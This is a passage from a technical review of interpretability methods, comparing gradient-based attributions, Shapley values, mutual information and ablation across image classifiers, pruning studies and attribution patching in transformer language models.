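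Plain gradients did badly, as expected, because a linear effect has the same gradient in every row. Their correlations varied widely around zero for continuous features and were sometimes negative for categorical ones. Gradient times input worked for linear effects but did worse on nonlinear ones. Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT with an average baseline, and methods that approximate Shapley values all had high correlations throughout.

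The correlations were lower for weak effects. Networks also have more trouble learning weak effects from noisy data, so the attribution methods may not be the cause.

The results also depended on how the data were prepared. Methods with a baseline of zero did well when the researchers standardised each continuous feature to have a mean of zero. They did worse when the features were unscaled or divided by their largest absolute value, because zero was then no longer a typical value. Numbering the categories of a categorical feature caused a similar problem, but giving each category its own column did not. Using the average as the baseline largely fixed these problems. Two auditors using the same method could therefore reach different conclusions about similar models because only one developer had standardised the columns.

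Koenen and Wright also tested whether a method can tell which features matter at all. They simulated 20 features, only ten of which affected the outcome, and took the ten features a method scored highest in each row as its answer. Plain gradients were now almost perfect for linear and categorical effects, and did very well for nonlinear effects even with little training data. Methods with a single average baseline were much weaker, although in the earlier test they had tracked the contributions about as well as the Shapley-based methods. The Shapley-based methods did well on both tests, and outperformed plain gradients on this one when effects were nonlinear and there was plenty of training data.

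The reversal comes from rows where an important feature equals its baseline value and so gets a score of zero. In those rows, an irrelevant feature with a slightly nonzero score can rank above it. Ranking by the gradient avoids this because the important feature's gradient stays large.

Koenen and Wright conclude that differences in baseline cause most of the disagreement between methods. On COMPAS, a dataset about criminal reoffending, they found that most methods other than plain gradients gave highly correlated scores for the same feature across people, but ranked the features differently for the same person. When feature effects add up, changing the baseline only shifts a feature's scores by a constant, which doesn't affect the correlation.

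The simulations contained no correlated features or interactions, the conditions that in theory make the methods disagree. They are good evidence that trained networks follow the theory in the additive case, but they do not establish that baselines explain most disagreement in other cases.

### How the order changes with the key

The table compares the methods across these tests. A dash means that the results described above do not include the method.

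| Method | Suppressor images: associated with the label | DiFull: able to affect the output | BlockMNIST, ordinary network: digit rather than pattern | Simulated tables: size of contribution | Simulated tables: any effect at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance with output (Pattern) | near-perfect | – | – | – | – |
| Plain gradient | highlights suppressors | near-perfect | highlights both | around zero | near-perfect for linear effects |
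| Integrated gradients | – | near-perfect | highlights both | high with average baseline | weak with average baseline |
| Occlusion or permutation | about 0.6 | good | highlights both | – | – |
| Shapley-based methods | moderate | – | – | high | good |

Mutual information would probably do well in the first column and fail in the second. In DiFull, the bottom-right photograph always shows the same class as the top-left one, so its content is associated with the top-left score even though it cannot affect that score. This is the copied-feature problem in a trained network. Gradients show the opposite pattern because they assign credit to suppressors but not to disconnected photographs. These results don't show that either family is generally more accurate, because the two answer keys define a correct attribution differently.

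A single benchmark ranking also means little, because a method's rank can depend on the question being tested. In Koenen and Wright's simulations, plain gradients were among the worst methods for one question and among the best for the other, with the same kind of data and network.

### Planted cues

Auditors usually look for problems in attribution maps without knowing beforehand which cues the model uses. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether this works. They trained image classifiers on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, after adding a cue to the training images of one class. The cue was a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background.

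They then tested whether each network relied on the cue. They added the cue to images that the network had assigned to other classes and counted how many switched to the cue's class. They called a network spurious if more than 85% switched, and normal if fewer than 10% did for every cue and class. This test measures reliance directly, which makes the answer key unusually trustworthy.

For images containing the tag, Adebayo and colleagues compared each attribution map with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. They used a standard measure of image similarity, which equals 1 for identical images.

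| Images and network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays, relies on tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Hand X-rays, does not | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Knee X-rays, relies on tag | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| Knee X-rays, does not | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Dogs, relies on tag | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dogs, does not | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

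All four methods highlighted the tag both in networks that relied on it and in networks that did not. For dogs, the plain gradient maps of the normal network were closer to the ideal than those of the spurious network. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that the network relies on it. No method reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

If the auditor's images don't contain the cue, the maps can expose a spurious network only if they look odd in some other way. On such images, the similarity between maps from spurious and normal networks was 0.32 to 0.42 for every method except guided backpropagation. Adebayo and colleagues treat scores in this range as weak similarity, so the maps did differ. That helps an auditor only if maps from two normal networks differ less and the auditor can tell which differences matter.

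A study with 200 participants suggests that people struggle to do this. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for deployment, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The spurious network's median rating was 4 without any explanation. It was 3 with SmoothGrad maps, whether or not participants had been warned about possible cues. Participants clearly rejected the network, with a median of 2, only when they had been warned and also saw results from TCAV, a method that tests the network's response to concepts a person has named in advance.

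#### Why normal networks' maps highlight the cue

*Feature salience* (2026) proposes that the false alarms occur because the maps mostly follow whatever stands out in the image. The study used 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs, some with a translucent watermark. The watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in the confounded training set, on half of each in the balanced set, and on none in the third set.

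Test performance confirmed that the networks trained on confounded images had learned the shortcut. Their AUROC for telling cats from dogs was 0.92 on confounded test images but 0.79 on balanced ones. Networks trained on balanced images scored about 0.89 on both test sets.

The attribution maps barely reflected this difference. The researchers applied five methods, including integrated gradients and a Shapley-based method, and measured how much attribution fell on the watermarked area relative to the average for the image. This ratio was about 2 with the watermark and about 1 without it, regardless of how the network was trained. The presence of the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variance in the ratio, while the type of training (confounded or balanced) explained only 2% to 3%.

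The watermark scored highest in the networks trained without watermarks. This is an error under the association key, but the high scores may partly reflect real reliance on the watermark. Those networks' AUROC fell from 0.90 on images without watermarks to 0.85 on the confounded test images, so the unfamiliar watermark evidently changed their outputs. The comparison between confounded and balanced networks is stronger evidence against the methods, because those two groups behaved very differently but still produced similar scores.

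A second experiment reversed the colour encoding, so that dark pixels had high values. The pictures and the networks' accuracy stayed essentially the same, but for the Shapley-based method and one version of LRP, the watermark now lowered the attribution to its area. A likely reason is that the baseline is commonly zero, which means black in one encoding and white in the other. This is the scaling problem from Koenen and Wright's tables, but here an auditor could easily mistake it for a finding about the network.

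The study tested one type of network with the methods' default settings, so the methods might do better with other networks or settings. But the results were similar when the researchers changed the brightness of whole photographs of animals and vehicles. For every method except one, the attribution to brightness depended much more on the brightness of the test image than on how the network had been trained.

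#### Information that people cannot see

A single number for the watermarked area could miss subtler differences elsewhere in the map. In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) looked for such differences by training a classifier to recognise the maps of spurious networks. They also criticised the similarity scores that Adebayo and colleagues had used. In their own synthetic test, maps of pure noise scored 0.965 and ideal maps scored 1, so a map can score high without being informative.

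For each cue, the experiment used 100 trained networks that relied on it and 100 that did not. The classifier learned from the maps of 70 networks of each kind and was tested on the maps of the remaining 30. With integrated gradients, its accuracy was 72% to 83% on dSprites, which contains simple flat shapes, and 99% to 100% on 3dshapes, which contains simple three-dimensional scenes. On 3dshapes, it was at least 98% accurate even for images that lacked the cue and belonged to other classes, where a person would see nothing unusual.

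As with a probe, the classifier's accuracy puts a lower bound on the information in the maps. The two kinds of network were equally common, so 80% accuracy means that a map carries at least 0.28 bits, out of a possible 1, about which kind it came from. The maps therefore contain evidence of reliance, even where the participants in the earlier study could not find it.

But the classifier had to learn from 140 networks whose reliance on that cue was already known. It is much simpler for an auditor who knows the cue to paste it into some images and count how many predictions change.

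## Neuron rankings in image classifiers compared with ablation

An auditor can test whether a classifier uses a watermark by pasting it into photographs and counting the changed predictions, but nobody knows in advance which neurons inside a trained network should score highly. Researchers who rank neurons therefore usually take ablation as the reference. They remove a neuron, measure how much worse the network performs, and check which scores that require less computation would have predicted the drop. Here, a network "uses" a neuron if its loss or accuracy depends on that neuron.

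Most of these comparisons come from pruning, in which engineers delete neurons to make a network smaller and faster. The main ones date from 2016 to 2019 and use older image classifiers, but they compare gradients, mutual information and ablation on the same neurons.

### Removing every feature map in turn

In *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016) further trained VGG-16, a convolutional image classifier, on photographs of 200 species of birds. Its 13 convolutional layers contain 4,224 feature maps. A feature map is the output of one filter at every position in the image, and these studies treat it as a single neuron. They set each map to zero in turn, recorded the change in loss on the training images, and ranked the maps by the absolute size of that change.

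Their gradient score estimates the same change without removing anything. If $h$ is a map's activation and $C$ is the loss, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

$$C(h=0) \approx C(h) - \frac{\partial C}{\partial h}\,h,$$

so removing the map should change the loss by about $\left|\frac{\partial C}{\partial h}\,h\right|$. This is gradient times input, applied inside the network, and attribution patching takes the same step. They averaged the product over positions in the map, took its absolute value for each image, and averaged over images. The absolute value is essential, because training drives the average gradient of the loss towards zero and signed products would cancel.

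The mutual information score was the mutual information between a map's activation, divided into intervals, and the correct label. It used neither the network's output nor the weights applied to the map.

The table gives each score's rank correlation with ablation. For the last column, Molchanov and colleagues divided each score by the square root of the sum of squared scores in its layer, which puts the layers on a common scale.

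| Score | Within layers | Across layers, raw | Across layers, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.73 |
| Mutual information with label | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| Mean activation | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Size of weights | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

The comparison favors the gradient score because it approximates the ablation effect used as the reference. Its 0.73 therefore mostly measures how well a straight line predicts the effect of setting a map to zero. Mutual information and mean activation both lack this advantage, but mean activation, which uses no labels or gradients, still beat mutual information in all 13 layers. A likely reason is that zeroing a map that is already close to zero changes very little, and mutual information does not account for this because it ignores scale.

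The size of the gap depends on depth:

| Layer | Gradient times activation | Mutual information | Mean activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.41 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.14 | 0.48 |
| 7 | 0.71 | 0.12 | 0.54 |
| 8 | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| 11 | 0.72 | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| 13 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.77 |

Mutual information predicts ablation damage worst in the middle of the network and best in the last convolutional layer. The last layer's maps feed the final classifier, so the classifier probably uses the maps there that distinguish species. Maps in the middle may matter mainly in combination with others, as the two bits of an exclusive-or do. Molchanov and colleagues did not test this explanation. The gradient score is also weakest in the middle, and in layer 13 it does no better than mean activation.

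The mutual information results come from this one network and dataset, while the gradient score was also tested on four other network-dataset pairs. Its within-layer correlation was between 0.60 and 0.81 in the three pairs with small datasets, but only 0.58 for AlexNet, an older classifier, on the large ImageNet dataset. The size of the weights did about as well there, at 0.57.

Removing some feature maps lowers the loss. When Molchanov and colleagues pruned these maps first, the network lost accuracy faster than when they ranked maps by the absolute change in loss.

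### Skip connections and batch normalisation

The 2016 score matched ablation poorly on newer designs. In *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning*, Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues (2019) applied it to networks with skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and combine it with later outputs. Across all tested layers, the score's rank correlation with ablation was 0.29 on ResNet-101 and 0.47 on DenseNet-201.

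The replacement score multiplies each feature map by a gate fixed at 1 and squares the derivative of the loss with respect to that gate. The correlations rose to 0.97 and 0.93. On VGG11, a network without skip connections, the new score's correlation reached 0.999.

These figures depend on where the gate sits. Many networks use batch normalisation, which subtracts a feature map's mean over the current batch of images and divides by its standard deviation. On ResNet-18, a gate after this step gave a correlation of 0.92 across all layers, and a gate before it gave 0.30. The arithmetic explains most of the drop. Multiplying the map by any positive number $z$ leaves the normalised value where it was:

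$$\frac{zh - z\mu}{z\sigma} = \frac{h-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

Nudging the gate therefore changes nothing and the derivative is zero, yet fully closing the gate removes the map. This is the flat-spot problem of plain gradients, caused here by an ordinary component of the network. The cancellation holds only for the batch as a whole, which fits another of their results. A score that combined separate gradients for each image kept a correlation of 0.90 even with the gate still in the wrong place.

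### The dispute over selective neurons

While the pruning work was going on, other researchers were studying neurons that respond to a single class, on the natural assumption that such neurons matter. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested the assumption with a selectivity index,

$$\frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}},$$

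where $\mu_{\max}$ is the neuron's average activity for its favourite class and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ its average for all the others. The index is 1 for a neuron that responds to one class only, and 0 for a neuron that responds equally to all.

Morcos and colleagues found that a neuron's selectivity was a poor predictor of the damage from ablating it. The rank correlation between the two was 0.095 in a fully connected network for handwritten digits. In a convolutional network for CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so ablating more selective neurons tended to do less damage. Mutual information with the class was also generally a poor predictor, although it had some relationship with the damage in the very early and very late layers of the CIFAR-10 network, which resembles the pattern in VGG-16. They suggested that highly selective neurons may even be harmful, and that explaining networks through such neurons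 may be misleading.

In *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) re-examined whether neurons that are more informative about the class matter more to the network. They trained at least 35 small fully connected networks per setting, on digits, clothing and CIFAR-10. They treated each neuron as on or off, computed its mutual information with the class, and then removed neurons cumulatively, starting from the least or the most informative. If mutual information tracks importance, removing the least informative neurons first should do less damage than removing neurons in random order, and removing the most informative first should do more.

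Across whole digit-classification networks, removing the least informative neurons first did more damage than removing neurons at random. The difference was slight with one training method and severe with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. But within single layers of ReLU networks, the score mostly worked as it should.

A relationship that holds inside every group and reverses when the groups are pooled is known as Simpson's paradox. Six invented neurons are enough to show it:

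| Neuron | Layer | Mutual information with class (bits) | Accuracy lost on removal (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.1 | 6 |
| B | 1 | 0.2 | 7 |
| C | 1 | 0.3 | 8 |
| D | 2 | 0.6 | 1 |
| E | 2 | 0.7 | 2 |
| F | 2 | 0.8 | 3 |

The rank correlation between a neuron's information and the damage from ablating it is 1 within each layer, but −0.54 across all six neurons. Removing the three least informative neurons eliminates all of layer 1, which is the worst possible choice of three. Dividing each neuron's score by the root sum of squares of the scores in its layer, as Molchanov and colleagues did in 2016, raises the correlation across all six to 0.37.

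In the real networks, first-layer neurons detect general features that individually carry little information about the class, but all later layers depend on them. Individual second-layer neurons are more informative, but removing one does less damage. Each layer is a function of the one before it, so the total information a layer holds about the class cannot grow with depth. If individual neurons become more informative while the total doesn't grow, the information they carry must overlap more.

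Amjad and colleagues conclude that researchers should not compare these scores across layers. The VGG-16 results suggest the same for gradients, because the pooled correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.73 after normalisation.

The paradox does not fully explain the disagreement, because Morcos and colleagues also examined layers separately. They found most of the negative correlation in the early layers of their CIFAR-10 network and no relationship in the later layers. Batch normalisation is a better explanation. Morcos and colleagues used it in their convolutional networks, and when Amjad and colleagues trained networks with it, their own positive result faded, and removing informative neurons did about as much damage as removing random ones. They also found only weak relationships in networks with sigmoid neurons. Morcos and colleagues had found that batch normalisation made individual neurons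 less selective but more informative, so it may spread class information over many neurons, leaving the network able to do without any one of them.

The effect of removing selective neurons also depends on depth in larger networks. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, removed neurons from ResNet-50 networks. Removing random neurons did more damage than removing selective ones in the early and middle parts, but less in the last part. They also found that penalising selectivity from the start of training made the final network worse, while starting the penalty after five epochs made little difference. Some neurons may therefore be necessary during training but not in the finished network. Ablating a finished network cannot detect this, a limitation that *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) had already pointed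 out.

### Damage to single classes

Overall accuracy can also hide what a neuron does. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, removed single neurons from a version of AlexNet that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. One neuron responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. A loss of 23 points in one class out of 365 lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points.

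The bed neuron was not unusual. In the last convolutional layer, more than half of the neurons lowered some class's accuracy by over 10 points when ablated, and the largest drop was 50 points. Picking the worst of 365 classes will always turn up some large drops, so Zhou and colleagues repeated the test on random combinations of neurons. Ablating these combinations did less damage to the worst-hit classes than ablating individual neurons did.

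Both sides of the dispute were therefore right, but about different quantities. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that ablating more selective neurons reduces overall accuracy less, but found that it does more damage to the class each neuron affects most. The correlation between a neuron's activation and the network's predicted probability for each class was enough to identify the most affected class for 38% of neurons, compared with less than 1% by guessing. An association measure can thus help show what a network relies on when both the measure and the reliance concern the same class.

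### One neuron at a time, or many together

Suppose two neurons each output 1 for every picture of a bird and 0 for anything else, and the network answers "bird" when their sum exceeds ½. Removing either neuron alone changes no answers, but removing both makes the network miss every bird. The derivative of the sum with respect to each neuron is 1, so the gradient identifies both as important, as does mutual information.

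Suppose the network now caps the sum at 1 before using it. The uncapped sum for a bird is 2, so small changes have no effect and the gradient is zero. The gradient and single ablation now both give each neuron a score of zero. They can fail together because the gradient also estimates the effect of changing one neuron while the others stay fixed.

Real networks have this kind of redundancy. In the fourth hidden layer of their CIFAR-10 networks, Amjad and colleagues had to remove about 250 of the highest-ranked neurons to destroy classification, but 100 of those neurons were enough to preserve it. They also report that *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) often found that removing a pair of neurons did more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each alone.

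Training can create such backups. Morcos and colleagues noted that a network can withstand dropout by copying information to only as many neurons as necessary. They trained networks with dropout on randomly assigned labels, which a network can only memorise. Accuracy held up until they had removed about the same fraction of neurons as dropout had switched off in training, then dropped sharply.

Cumulative ablation detects redundancy, but the result depends on the order of removal, and nobody can test every subset of 4,224 feature maps. Researchers therefore usually use a greedy method, removing the least damaging neuron, measuring all the others again, and repeating. In their 2019 study, Molchanov and colleagues could check every combination of the 16 filters in the first layer of a small network. The greedy choice was nearly as good as the best one as long as they removed only a few filters.

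On ResNet-18, a ranking computed once and kept fixed did clearly worse than one updated after each neuron was removed, even when the fixed ranking came from ablation. A neuron's importance changes once a neuron that backs it up is removed, so no single ranking can describe both the intact network and the pruned one.

The choice of replacement value also makes ablation results less certain. Morcos and colleagues found that setting feature maps to their mean did more damage than setting them to zero. Amjad and colleagues could not reproduce this in general, and in their networks the better choice varied with the layer and the training method.

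### Pruning by joint information

A score that rates neurons one at a time will keep both copies of a duplicated neuron and discard both halves of an exclusive-or. Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Mutual Information Preserving Neural Network Pruning*, avoid both mistakes by asking what a neuron adds to the rest of its layer. With $X_l$ for the neurons still present in layer $l$, they keep neuron $i$ only if

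$$I(X_l; X_{l+1}) - I(X_l\setminus X_l^i;\, X_{l+1}) > 0,$$

that is, if the next layer becomes harder to predict without it. They test the least informative neurons first and apply each decision before making the next. When two neurons are copies, the first to come up goes, and the second then has to stay.

Mutual information can't be computed exactly here, so the method trains a small network to reconstruct the next layer's activations. It then hides one neuron, retrains the network briefly, and removes the neuron if the error returns to its earlier level.

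The procedure suits pruning because engineers retrain the network afterwards. It suits an audit less well because of the copied-feature problem. If the next layer uses only one of two identical neurons, the procedure may delete that one and keep the other.

*Strategic Fusion Optimizes Transformer Compression* (2025) uses mutual information to score whole transformer layers, measuring how much information each layer carries about the target and how much it shares with the next layer. These scores include information that a layer's neurons carry jointly, but they do not show which neurons matter.

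### Similar comparisons in transformers

*Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026) compared gradients with ablation in small transformers that reverse or sort lists of numbers. Each transformer has 20 components, made up of 16 attention heads and four other blocks. The rank correlation between the two methods averaged 0.72 for reversing and 0.27 for sorting, and was −0.18 in one sorting network. The gradients ranked components in early layers too high and components in the last layer too low.

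The scoring may explain some of this. Ye used the size of the gradient with respect to a component's weights, rather than the product of gradient and activation, which estimates the effect of ablation. Ye also corrected for the number of weights but not for the layer, although typical gradients were more than three times as large in the second layer as in the fourth. Molchanov and colleagues had found the same problem in VGG-16 and largely fixed it by normalising within layers.

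Redundancy accounts for another part of the disagreement between gradients and ablation. Ye selected components that had large gradients but little effect when removed. In the sorting networks, removing one of these lowered accuracy by about 3 points on average, and removing them together lowered it by 44. In one network, removing them separately raised accuracy by half a point on average, while removing them together reduced it from 73% to zero. Ye describes the joint damage as 14 times what the separate results predict, but that figure divides the loss from several components by the average loss from one. If the joint test removed two components, as Ye's other ablations did, the joint loss would be about seven times the prediction. Still, the large gradients correctly indicated that these components mattered as a group, and single ablation was misleading.

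In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) applied measures of joint information to large language models, including Gemma, Llama and Qwen. They recorded how strongly each attention head responded over 100 generated tokens, and estimated the synergy and redundancy of every pair of heads over time. They used pairs because a full decomposition over all heads is intractable. Heads in the middle layers were mostly synergistic, and heads in the early and late layers were mostly redundant.

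Removing heads in order of synergy changed the models' output more than removing them in random order. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of heads also lowered scores on mathematics problems more than adding it to random heads, and adding it to redundant heads lowered them least. This fits the theory that synergy is fragile and redundancy protective. But the synergistic heads are mainly in the middle layers, where damage might be worse for other reasons. Repeating the test on heads within a single layer would show whether synergy matters apart from layer position.

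The advantage of association measures near the output may not carry over to transformers either. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) examined ViT-B, a transformer that classifies images, by removing components associated with a class, chosen either by their activity or by their measured contribution to the output. Activations carried more information about the class in deeper layers. But in the late layers the most active features worked against the class, and removing components chosen by contribution impaired recognition of the intended class more selectively than removing those chosen by activity.

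## Gradient estimates compared with measured interventions in transformers

Here, a model "uses" a component if replacing the component's activation with its value from a contrasting prompt changes the output. Activation patching measures this effect directly, but it requires a separate run of the model for every component on every prompt. The language model Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads and about 459,000 neurons in its MLP blocks, the layers that process each word's representation separately. Attribution patching estimates the effects of all these components at once from two forward passes and one backward pass. Researchers therefore tend to use the estimates to choose a shortlist and run real interventions only on that shortlist, so a component that the estimate misses may never be tested.

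### The first term of a series

Let $a$ be a component's activation on the original prompt, $a+\delta$ its activation on the contrasting prompt, and $M$ a number read from the output, such as the log-probability of the right answer. If $M$ is smooth, a Taylor expansion gives

$$M(a+\delta) - M(a) = \nabla M\cdot\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\delta + \Phi(\delta).$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes with $a$, and $\Phi$ is the sum of all terms of third order and above. Activation patching measures the left side of the equation, while attribution patching keeps only the first term on the right. Molchanov and colleagues used the same approximation to estimate the effect of zeroing a feature map.

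If $M(a) = a^2$ and $a$ moves from 1 to 0, the true effect is −1. The gradient at 1 is 2 and $a$ changes by −1, so the gradient estimate is −2, twice the true effect. The second derivative is 2, so the second-order term is $\tfrac12 \times 2 \times (-1)^2 = 1$. Adding it to −2 gives the true effect, −1.

If $M(a) = \min(a, 1)$ and $a$ moves from 3 to 0, the output falls from 1 to 0, so the true effect is again −1. But the function is flat at 3 and slopes only below 1, so the gradient and second derivative at 3 are both zero, and so are the estimate and its correction. This problem with plain gradients is called saturation. Integrated gradients recover the full −1 because they also include the sloping part of the path.

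In transformers, saturation often occurs in the softmax, the function that turns an attention head's raw scores into weights that add up to 1. If a head puts 99.9% of its weight on one word, a small change in the scores barely changes the weights, but scores from a different prompt can move the head's attention to another word.

### How large the errors are

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared gradient estimates with measured effects on three tasks, for the attention heads of models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. In the names task, the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the contrasting prompt swaps a name. In the years task, it must end a sentence about a war with a later year than the one in which the war began. In the facts task, it completes a factual statement. In the years and facts tasks, the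 contrasting prompt replaces one token with a random one.

Their main error measure is the average absolute error on the five heads with the largest measured effects, divided by the range of the measured effects. The table gives this error as a percentage for attribution patching and three refinements, explained below.

| Task and model | Attribution patching | One second-order correction | Five corrected steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
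|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, GPT-2 | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Names, Pythia-410M | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Names, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Names, Gemma-2-2B | 16.5 | 9.1 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Names, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | – |
| Years, GPT-2 | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 | 33.0 |
| Years, Pythia-410M | 35.7 | 25.6 | 21.5 | 24.6 |
| Years, Gemma-2-2B | 7.4 | 0.6 | – | – |
| Years, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.5 | 7.8 | 6.5 | – |
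| Facts, Pythia-410M | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 | 63.9 |
| Facts, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.6 | 35.8 | 32.1 | 32.0 |
| Facts, Gemma-2-2B | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Facts, Llama-3.1-8B | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | – |
| Facts, Gemma-2-9B | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | – |

Attribution patching's errors range from 7% to 69% and depend more on the task than on model size. The facts task has the largest errors in every model that Zhang and Wang tested on it.

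Attribution patching is much more accurate for the typical head than for the top five. Across all heads, the median relative error was 4% to 7% in the four models where it was measured, and one correction cut it to about 1% or less. The method is therefore least accurate for many of the heads that researchers most want to identify.

### Adding the second-order term

The correction adds $\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\delta$ to the estimate. The full Hessian $H$ is far too large to compute, but the formula needs only the product $H\delta$, which can be computed by differentiating the gradient along $\delta$. In practice, the calculation takes a little under three times as long with the correction.

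A single correction lowered the error in 13 of the 14 cases. The exception was the names task on Pythia-410M, where the error rose from 22% to 47% because the change in activation was too large for a second-order approximation. Zhang and Wang address this by splitting the change into several smaller steps and correcting the estimate at each one. In theory, this divides the remaining error by the square of the number of steps.

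The saturating curve $M(a) = 1 - e^{-a}$ shows how one correction can overshoot:

| Function and change | True effect | First-order estimate | One correction | Five corrected steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a^2$, from 1 to 0 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| $\min(a,1)$, from 3 to 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −0.60 |
| $1-e^{-a}$, from 3 to 0 | −0.95 | −0.15 | −0.37 | −0.90 |
| $1-e^{-a}$, from 0 to 3 | 0.95 | 3.00 | −1.50 | 0.88 |

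The last two rows use the same curve and the same pair of activations. The estimate is about a sixth of the true effect when the gradient is taken at the flat end, but three times too large when it is taken at the steep end, where one correction gives it the wrong sign. A component's estimated importance can therefore depend heavily on which of the two prompts supplies the gradient.

The corrections worked much less well on facts, where five steps still left errors of 32% to 64%. This is puzzling because the version of integrated gradients in the table moves one head at a time and holds the others fixed, so with fine enough steps it should converge on the measured effect. Yet on the names task in Pythia-410M, its error was 17.3% with 10 steps and 18.5% with 35. An error that doesn't shrink with finer steps is hard to explain by curvature, and some of it may come from a mismatch between the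 quantities the experiment compares.

The corrections also did little to improve the overall ranking. Kendall's $\tau$ between attribution patching and the measured effects was between 0.35 and 0.72, and a single correction changed it by at most 0.015. Most of the improvement was near the cut-off for a shortlist. On the years task in GPT-2, attribution patching found 70% of the five most important heads, and the five-step correction found 83%.

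### Where the errors come from

Zhang and Wang attribute most of the error to how the rest of the network responds to a patch, rather than to the nonlinearity of the patched component. To test this on MLP neurons, they compared the curvature of the whole network with the curvature of the neuron's own activation function. The network's curvature was 2 to 66 times larger, and the correlation between the two was 0.04. Correcting the estimates with the activation function's curvature produced errors above 750%, worse than no correction.

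This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems. Let $z$ be a neuron's input and $a = f(z)$ its output. The chain rule gives

$$\frac{d^2M}{dz^2} = M'(a)\,f''(z) + M''(a)\,f'(z)^2.$$

The local curvature $f''(z)$ is multiplied by $M'(a)$, the sensitivity of the final output to this neuron, which varies between neurons. The local correction that Zhang and Wang tested, $\tfrac12 f''(z)\delta^2$, omits this factor, so it could fail badly even if everything after the neuron were linear.

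Their other results suggest that local nonlinearity matters a lot for neurons. In Pythia-410M, the median error was 35% when they patched a neuron's input but 4% when they patched its output. Both patches have the same true effect, because the input determines the output. Unless the two samples of neurons differed in some important way, most of the extra error must come from the neuron's own activation function. A researcher can avoid this error without extra computation by taking the gradient with respect to the neuron's output. Zhang and Wang's explanation is more convincing for attention heads, because they patched the heads' outputs.

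AtP*, which Kramár and colleagues introduced in 2024, is an earlier attempt to repair attribution patching. One part treats the softmax in attention separately, to deal with saturation. The other part, GradDrop, leaves out some gradient contributions during the backward pass, because positive and negative contributions can cancel and hide a component that matters. Zhang and Wang found no official code for AtP*, so they wrote their own version from its description and tested it. On Pythia-410M, this version reduced the median error for attention heads from 4.4% to 2.9%, while the second-order correction reduced it to 1.0%. For neuron inputs, AtP* made little difference.

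A third method, GIM, also changes how gradients pass through the softmax. In the same comparison, it reduced the median error for heads to 2.6%, but on the five most important heads it was significantly worse than attribution patching in 12 of 13 cases.

### A warning score

A researcher who can't afford to correct or check everything needs to know which estimates to distrust. Zhang and Wang propose a reliability score, which compares the second-order term with the estimate:

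$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^{\top}H\delta|}{2\,|\nabla M\cdot\delta|}.$$

A high score means an unreliable estimate, despite the name. For $a^2$, the score is $2/(2\times 2) = 0.5$, and the error is half the size of the estimate. A score near 1 means that the missing term is about as large as the estimate and could cancel it. For $\min(a,1)$, the formula gives zero divided by zero. Zhang and Wang treat any estimate of exactly zero as suspect, which would flag this case, but their correction would still leave the estimate at zero.

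The reliability score was most useful for attention head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2. This head had the seventh-largest measured effect on the names task, at 0.765, but attribution patching estimated the effect at 0.174 and ranked the head 27th, low enough to be left off most shortlists. Its reliability score was 1.32, well above the suggested threshold of 0.3. The correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th.

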